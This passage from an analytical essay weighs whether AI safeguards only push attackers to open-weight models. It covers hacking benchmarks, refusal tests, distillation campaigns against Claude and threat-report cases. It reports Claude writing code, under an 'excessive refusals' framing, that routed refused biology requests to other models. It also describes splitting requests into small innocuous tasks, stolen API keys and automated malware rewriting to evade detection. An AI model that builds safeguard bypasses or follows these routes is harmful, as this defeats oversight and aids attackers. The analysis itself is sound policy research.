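A bigger problem with the comparison is that ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, because it gives the model a vulnerable version of the software together with the patch that repairs it. Much of Mythos Preview's reputation comes from finding flaws, and the Glasswing defenders have used it to find more than 10,000. Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on unknown flaws. In one session with human researchers, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. That is impressive,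 but the session was guided by professionals and was not a controlled comparison with Mythos Preview.

The same objection applies more strongly to smaller models. Anthropic's team gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model turned the two into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. This is good evidence that a small open model can build exploits from known flaws very cheaply. It does not show that the model would have discovered either flaw itself, because the researchers pointed it to both.

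Epoch independently tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser through flaws that its maker, Mozilla, had fixed in public code but not yet in the copies on users' computers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model succeeded against six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Loading a malicious web page was enough to expose the victim's files. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). In every case the model also had to rediscover one flaw that nobody had published. The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

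Yet GLM-5.3 still lags on Epoch's broader measure. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, it matches closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because an index averages over many hacking skills, and GLM-5.3 may have caught up on exploit-building while still trailing on others. For exploit-building, Anthropic's restriction seems to have kept an equivalent out of public hands for around four months.

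Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the lag on hacking remained at four to seven months, an open-weight model would reach this level during 2027, though AISI does not claim to know whether the lag will hold.

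### How guarded the open-weight models are

Capability tests usually compare models with the closed developers' safeguards turned off. For example, CAISI turned off outer safeguards, such as classifiers, when it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Those scores therefore estimate h. A member of the public who uses a closed model for an attack gets only (1 − s)h, which may be much less.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

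Opus 4.7's refusals are good evidence about its safeguards, but they also weaken the comparison of ability. If SaferAI could not complete the benchmark on Opus 4.7, its estimate that GLM-5.2 trails by a few months must be based on other tests or on a comparison with GPT-5.5. However, the estimate agrees with those of AISI and CAISI.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests whose wording made a malicious purpose clear, but none of ten tasks that required it to build exploits step by step. The model most likely reacts to openly hostile language and not to the work itself. Security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a request without a stated motive is ambiguous. SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to CAISI's second kind, which could explain why the two groups' findings on refusal seem to differ.

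On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 refused more often than other Chinese models but answered much more often, and in more detail, than the US models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident reply that is wrong counts as compliance, though it could set an attacker back.

The newer open-weight models don't seem to be better protected. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the government tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the Claude result deserves more caution than the GLM-5.3 result.

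These tests all leave the refusal training in place, although a skilled user can remove it. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 and found that its refusals weakened while it kept most of its ordinary abilities. A model's original behaviour therefore matters mainly for unskilled attackers, and GLM-5.2's already allows exploit-building.

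ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how these differences affect an attacker's choice, if we use them as h and ignore the effort of switching. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. A freely available model as good as Mythos Preview would have to block more than 63% of an attacker's attempts before GLM-5.2 became the better option, since 57.2 × (1 − 0.63) is about 21. With Anthropic's counts of complete exploits, 50 for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, the threshold falls to about 11%. The two calculations use different scores and shouldn't be taken too literally, but they show that as the open model improves, weaker safeguards are enough to drive attackers to it, and they lose less by switching.

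### Hosted models and less careful developers

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can screen their requests much as the developer of a closed model does. The host can also add outside tools such as Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against written rules. Because these safeguards belong to the host, the same model may be well guarded on one service and unguarded on another.

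The government results provide little evidence of how guarded hosted copies are, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it rented, without adding safeguards. CAISI cautions that results might differ on Z.ai's own service or another company's, especially in tests of safeguards. An attacker blocked by one host can try another or, with enough money, rent servers as CAISI did.

For an attacker, a closed model from a less careful developer may be a better alternative than any open-weight model. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. An attacker who gets past Gemini's safeguards therefore has a stronger model and needs no special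 hardware.

A count of jailbreaks is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't show how long an ordinary person would need to find one or how useful the answers are once the safeguards fail. The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. An attacker who relies on a weakness in a closed model therefore depends on the developer not noticing it, which is a much greater disadvantage for a project that takes months than for a task that takes an afternoon.

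Developers also differ in how they control access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai instead evaluated its model with vetted security partners for two weeks, then released the weights under a permissive licence. This gave defenders a short head start, but after the release Z.ai could not control who used the model.

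### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks measure what a model can do once someone has it running. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular. In the compressed format that CAISI used, each parameter takes roughly one byte, so the weights alone fill about 750 gigabytes. Nine specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each could not hold them, and hardly anyone has such equipment at home.

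Paying a developer to run its model removes most of the hardware obstacle. AISI estimates that a full run of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones costs about $46 at the developer's advertised prices, and a run of DeepSeek V4-Pro $1.19. The same run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The obstacle is also temporary. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year before.

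A model's skill is harder to judge. AISI's ranges test a model working alone, without a person who could steer it past a difficult step. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its results probably slightly understate what they can do. Other tests may overstate a model's skill because experts set them up. Anthropic's 20 minutes of human attention came from security researchers who knew which flaws to combine. The published figures don't show whether a novice would get the same result even in 20 hours.

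Reliability also matters. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. That may be good enough for a criminal with many possible victims, but it is less useful to someone with a single target, whose first attempt may alert the defenders.

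The Last Ones has no defenders to alert and a planted route through the network, and the model starts with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks when someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. The much harder Zero Energy network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

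### Which harms have an adequate alternative

An alternative is adequate for a given harm if it gives an attacker enough help to succeed. Adequate open-weight models already exist for some kinds of hacking. GLM-5.3 can exploit flaws in a widely used browser before users receive the fix, at a price small criminal groups can afford. Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network. A closed developer that refuses to help with these tasks no longer prevents a competent attacker from doing them.

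There is no good evidence that any open-weight model is an adequate alternative for the hardest kinds of hacking. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome under the same conditions in which it succeeded against Firefox. AISI has reported success on Zero Energy only for OpenAI's two Astra models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that even strong closed models from earlier in 2026 fall short. The safeguards on the leading closed models therefore matter most for these kinds of hacking. That would change immediately if a less careful closed developer had a comparable model, even if open-weight models still lagged behind.

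Nobody knows whether a less-guarded model would be an adequate alternative for someone developing biological weapons, but there are reasons for concern. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that AI models were outperforming PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also estimated that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap applied to biology, open-weight models would have reached the same level by the late summer of 2026. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 add to the concern, and CAISI showed that the model will answer many questions that US models refuse.

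But answering questions falls far short of producing a weapon. Open-weight models' lead over Opus 4 in general ability doesn't show whether they would prevent the critical mistakes people still made with Opus 4's help in Anthropic's planning trial. Finding out would require a trial in which novices use a current open-weight model, ideally for real laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Even less is known about chemical weapons, because CAISI's refusal tests for GLM-5.2 covered only hacking and biology.

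## How distillation carries abilities into other models

An alternative model may get part of its ability from the model whose safeguards a person is trying to avoid. Another company can collect a closed model's answers and use them to improve its own model. This can increase the open-weight model's help, h, even if the closed model never answers a harmful question. The displacement model left out this effect by treating h as a fixed number, independent of the closed model.

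### How distillation works

A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. After throwing out the poor ones, the developer trains a second model, the student, to predict the rest. For a single answer, the usual training objective is to minimise

L(w) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; w)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's answer, and w is the student's parameters. P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, yₜ, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and Σₜ adds up the logarithms over the whole answer. The loss, L, measures how badly the student predicted the answer. A token that the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 90% adds 0.11. Training adjusts w to minimize the total loss over all the saved answers.

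Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

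A teacher can also grade the student's answers or write exercises for it. The developer then rewards the student for good results, so the student learns from the teacher without copying its text.

Distillation is legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, but these restrictions are terms of service rather than laws. American companies may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data.

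### Why the safeguards stay behind

The student learns only from the teacher's answers. A good answer to a hard problem shows how to break the problem into parts, check each step and recover from a mistake. A student that learns to predict thousands of such answers picks up some of these habits and can apply them to problems it wasn't trained on.

A student model cannot acquire classifiers, account checks or monitoring by training on its teacher's answers. A classifier does not change the text of the answers it lets through, and the company carries out account checks and monitoring outside the model.

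Distillation could carry over refusals, because a refusal is text and a student model trained on enough of them would learn to refuse too. But a company that asks a model for help with programming will see few refusals, and it can throw out the ones it gets.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that together they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access to American models. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

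The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. Moonshot's prompts also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. It also collected harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors. Anthropic's February list of targets does not include weapons or hacking.

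Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and compared the timing with MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

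In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to spot groups of accounts acting together. It shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the proxy services had exploited most often, and began work on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

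OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models and those of other American companies, according to Defense One (2026). *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies, including the original three. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are much larger than those from February:

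| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
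| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – |

The periods differ too much for a ranking, but the growth is clear. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April a US House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. A day later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published a memo promising to work with AI companies against distillation. In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies and issued technical advice. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of October, the US government had not put any of the six on its trade blacklist over distillation.

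### The replies and Anthropic's interests

The accused companies have said little in public. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* (2026) reports that CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies named in February. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

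China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", and a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. At private meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, Khaleej Times reports. Neither the public statements nor the private ones address the evidence about the accounts.

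Many online commenters had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. This is a fair point about Anthropic's consistency, but it is irrelevant to whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

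Anthropic's interests matter more for its claims about what the companies gained. It competes with them for customers and campaigns for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argued that people are wrong to treat Chinese progress as proof that these restrictions fail, because much of that progress depends on abilities taken from American models. This argument is stronger if distillation explains more of the progress, so Anthropic has a reason to overstate its effect.

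Anthropic has less reason to invent the accounts, and OpenAI, Google and the US agencies describe similar activity. But these sources may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities. Outsiders cannot check the attributions because Anthropic has not published the account records behind them.

### What the exchange counts show

If the attributions are right, the counts show that these companies valued Claude's output enough to go to considerable trouble to get it, but they don't measure how much ability the companies gained.

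An exchange may be anything from a long worked solution to a single grade. Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from paying customers to Claude over ten days, and that the customers believed the answers came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period may have been partly testing Claude, although Anthropic does not suggest that this affected the government evaluations.

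A small number of exchanges may also be enough to improve a model substantially. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were under 1% of the total, but about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai experiment. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it gives no figures, so the size of those gains is hard to judge.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) goes further and calls distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support for a claim about results. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5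 was released in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems more plausible. Even Kratsios accepts that distilled models cannot do everything the original can, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

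In his memo, he also warns that such models may appear to match the original on selected tests, ASIS International reports. That would fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 did worse on a private programming test than its developer's claims suggested. But a model trained on material that resembles the public tests would show the same pattern even without distillation. To measure the gain properly, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare them. For the models in dispute, only the accused companies have the data to do this.

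### Whether distillation causes weak safeguards

Anthropic wrote in its February post that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but it gave no test results. Several Chinese models had weak safeguards in later tests, which partly supports the claim, though GLM-5.2 still refused most openly malicious requests.

These tests cannot show that distillation is the cause. A model trained without a teacher also lacks reliable safeguards until its developer adds them. After distilling a model, a developer can still train it to refuse, run classifiers on its own service and keep the weights private, and Z.ai made its own decisions about these measures.

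The White House memo confusingly claims that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The student model never had the teacher's classifiers, so there are none to strip. The word "deliberately" is more useful, since it puts the responsibility on the second developer. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told CyberScoop that nobody enforces the guardrails on the copy, but the second developer could do so if it keeps the weights private.

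Distillation affects who has an ability and when. If Z.ai would have needed another year to reach a given level of hacking skill without American models, the public loses a year in which only better-guarded models would have had that skill. The loss is much smaller if Z.ai would have needed only another month. Z.ai's safeguards are equally weak in both cases, so how much distillation adds to the risk depends on the gain in ability, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

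### What tests of harmful answers leave out

Safeguard tests usually check whether a user can get harmful help from the model, but a company that distils the model may never ask for any. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking answers from a well-guarded model can make an open-weight model better at harmful tasks, though less so than harmful answers would. Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject.

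Several Anthropic employees co-wrote the study, so the two findings are not independent. The company benefits from alarm about distillation, but here it also admits a limit of its own safeguards. The finding that models learn more from harmful answers gives developers a reason to keep blocking such answers.

People can also misuse models in combination, as Jones and colleagues found in 2024. With distillation, however, the user no longer needs the guarded model once the student is trained, so the original developer cannot ban that user or watch for suspicious requests.

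The industry-wide test that Anthropic recommends already doesn't count harm from a model that someone downloads after Claude refuses. Anthropic could therefore pass the test even if Claude's answers had made that model much more dangerous.

In the invented example from the displacement model, when every attacker could switch, a closed model that blocked 95% of attempts reduced the help attackers received by 62.5% if the open-weight model had h = 3, but by only 12.5% if it had h = 7. If the closed model's own harmless answers had raised the open model's h from 3 to 7, they would have cancelled most of the safeguards' benefit, even though the block rate stayed at 95%. The real effect is probably smaller, because other sources of progress would also have raised h.

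A developer can also defend against distillation. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. Anthropic has restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, and it can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes other measures the US agencies advise, including limiting the depth of reasoning shown to suspected distillers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

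These defences can also push distillers towards other models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Distillers can choose which model to copy, just as attackers can choose which model to use, so one developer's defences achieve less if an equally good model is poorly guarded. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and blocking SenseTime's own accounts would not stop that.

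Some evidence suggests that the defences slow companies down. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A single anonymous person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on computing power could delay the model further. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model and says can match much larger ones.

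## What attackers and defenders do when a model refuses

Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI describe people who moved their work to an alternative model after a closed one refused it, so displacement happens. The same reports describe many others who worked hard to keep using a closed model after its developer tried to block them. Nobody knows how common each response is, because a developer rarely learns what a refused user did next.

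### Switching after a refusal

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to engineer mutations that would help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic linked the request to an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked having requests blocked, and had therefore built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

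Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator had access again within days. The platform's developer then made it send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform could now switch models automatically for dozens of scientists.

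Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines and treatments. The case is good evidence that blocked requests move to other models. It does not show how much help the scientists lost by switching, because Anthropic does not say how useful the competitor's answers were.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead and covered five of the plan's six themes.

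According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the campaign probably used locally hosted Chinese AI models. OpenAI, slightly more cautiously, says that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider programme behind it used local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. That programme also had hundreds of staff, who could have finished the plan without any model.

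The campaign reached almost nobody. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the videos on YouTube had single-digit view counts. The anti-Takaichi accounts were mostly new, so they would probably have failed even if ChatGPT hadn't refused to help. In another case in the same report, a Russian operation used ChatGPT to write seven tweets in one batch, and different accounts posted six of them. One got over 150,000 views and another got 57, a difference OpenAI attributed mainly to the accounts' follower counts.

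Another user, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, moved to weaker models from the same company. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic describes the help as limited and mainly clerical, although it included designing studies, which most scientists would not call clerical. If that assessment is roughly right, the stronger models' safeguards hindered this user considerably, even though they did not end the project.

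The easiest response to a refusal is to ask the same model in a different way. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

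### Attackers who keep using closed models

State-backed hackers have the money and skill to run an open-weight model on their own servers, but some appear to have used Claude anyway. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that had used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks, and it has found others since. One Russian group built a system around Claude that checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

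Criminals also steal access to closed models. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model and failed each time.

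People also work around bans on whole countries. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably Chinese, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The network used ChatGPT to write posts against building data centres in the United States.

Attackers may have chosen the closed models because they were better, and for an unreleased Claude model that is surely part of the reason. Stolen keys are also attractive because, according to Anthropic, the thief can resell them, run attacks at someone else's expense and hide among the owner's ordinary traffic. An attacker with a free key may prefer Claude even to an equally capable open-weight model, because running the open-weight model requires hardware.

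The safeguards may also have hindered attackers too little to make them look elsewhere. The Russian group got its malware rewritten, so it had no reason to switch models, and its continued use of Claude is poor evidence of what it would do if Claude began to refuse consistently. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, apart from one case of distillation. The attackers may have stayed on older Claude models because those were easier to misuse. Some misuse of the newer models may also have gone unnoticed.

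Some attackers use several models at once. A Chinese company that ran more than 20 fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. It used another company's small model to suggest replies for its human staff and an image model to make profile pictures. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets while running a separate model on an internal network. OpenAI found a pro-Russian propagandist who asked ChatGPT to write instructions for Google's Gemini. None of these people seems to have been reacting to a refusal. They chose different models for different jobs, but someone who already uses two models can easily switch if one refuses.

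### Offenders who choose open-weight models

The best evidence that offenders choose open-weight models to avoid being monitored comes from child sexual abuse imagery. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper (2025) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such imagery online. The charity found that offenders who generate it favour open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where others have little opportunity to moderate or detect what they do.

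For these offenders, privacy may matter more than quality. An image model can also run on a good home computer, whereas the strongest open-weight language models need specialised hardware. The finding therefore applies to cases where an open model is cheap, private and good enough. Hackers and would-be poisoners have the same reason to want privacy, but we can't safely assume that they already behave the same way.

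Altered copies are easy to find. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Casper counted about 7,000 models that users had deliberately trained to drop their safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that by autumn 2026 the site listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common name for models with their refusals removed. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. These counts don't show how many people use the models or why, and many users probably just find refusals annoying.

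### What developers can detect on closed models

A developer that runs its own model can notice misuse, investigate it and tell others. In the chikungunya case, the blocked request led Anthropic to investigate. It found the whole platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's traffic, and passed its findings to governments and the other AI companies involved. Counting blocked answers would not capture this benefit of refusals.

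Users also reveal things that governments would struggle to learn. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test launch apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Another user, who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

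OpenAI likewise learned of the anti-Takaichi campaign only because the user came back for help with the report. The report named the campaign's hashtags, which investigators used to find posts on several websites. If the user had asked a local copy of Qwen to polish the report, OpenAI would probably have known only about the original request.

Detecting misuse does not always end the harm. The chikungunya platform was running again within days of the ban, and the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Detection can also come late or depend on outsiders. Anthropic began investigating the Central African operation after a tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Some users also hide what they write by using services for which the developer keeps no record of conversations.

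Still, a ban forces an attacker to open new accounts, steal more keys or rebuild a network, and each of these is another chance to get caught. No developer can force someone running a downloaded model to do any of this. Strict refusals can also make misuse harder to detect. The refusal exposed the chikungunya platform, but once the platform's developer had diverted sensitive questions to other models, Anthropic was much less likely to see them.

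### Why threat reports cannot measure displacement

The two clearest cases of switching came to light because the people kept using the guarded model. One used Claude to program the fallback, and the other asked ChatGPT to polish a report. If someone left for good after the first refusal, the developer would not be able to tell from its records whether they had switched to another model or given up.

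A developer can infer little from its own figures. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some kind of misuse, 600 with a closed model and 400 with an open-weight one. The closed model's developer detects half of its cases. It then strengthens its safeguards, and 200 of the 600 people leave.

| | Before | All 200 switch | All 200 give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using the closed model | 600 | 400 | 400 |
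| Attackers using the open model | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Cases the developer detects | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| All attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The developer sees a fall of one third in either case, so it cannot tell whether the total has fallen by a fifth or not at all.

The published cases are a small and unusual selection even of the misuse that developers find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind. For a separate study of hacking, Anthropic chose 832 accounts, banned between March 2025 and March 2026, that it knew enough about to analyse the attackers' techniques. Its September 2026 threat report is narrower still, since the company picked the most notable and novel cases. Attackers who leave few traces are less likely to appear in any of these sources.

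The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable records, so it may never find out if its assumptions about attackers are wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that such a developer must anticipate its attackers before release, because it can neither monitor nor withdraw the model afterwards. He also finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated.

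Victims and investigators can sometimes study the results of misuse, as the Internet Watch Foundation does with images, but this is harder with hacking. When an AI system broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, the company recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not identify the model behind them. Closed developers' reports therefore contain many cases of closed-model misuse, while there are few reports of open-weight misuse. This difference in reporting doesn't show which kind of model attackers use more.

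### What happens when police protect one street

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, which is whether protecting one place with better locks or more patrols simply displaces theft to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations where it could have appeared. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

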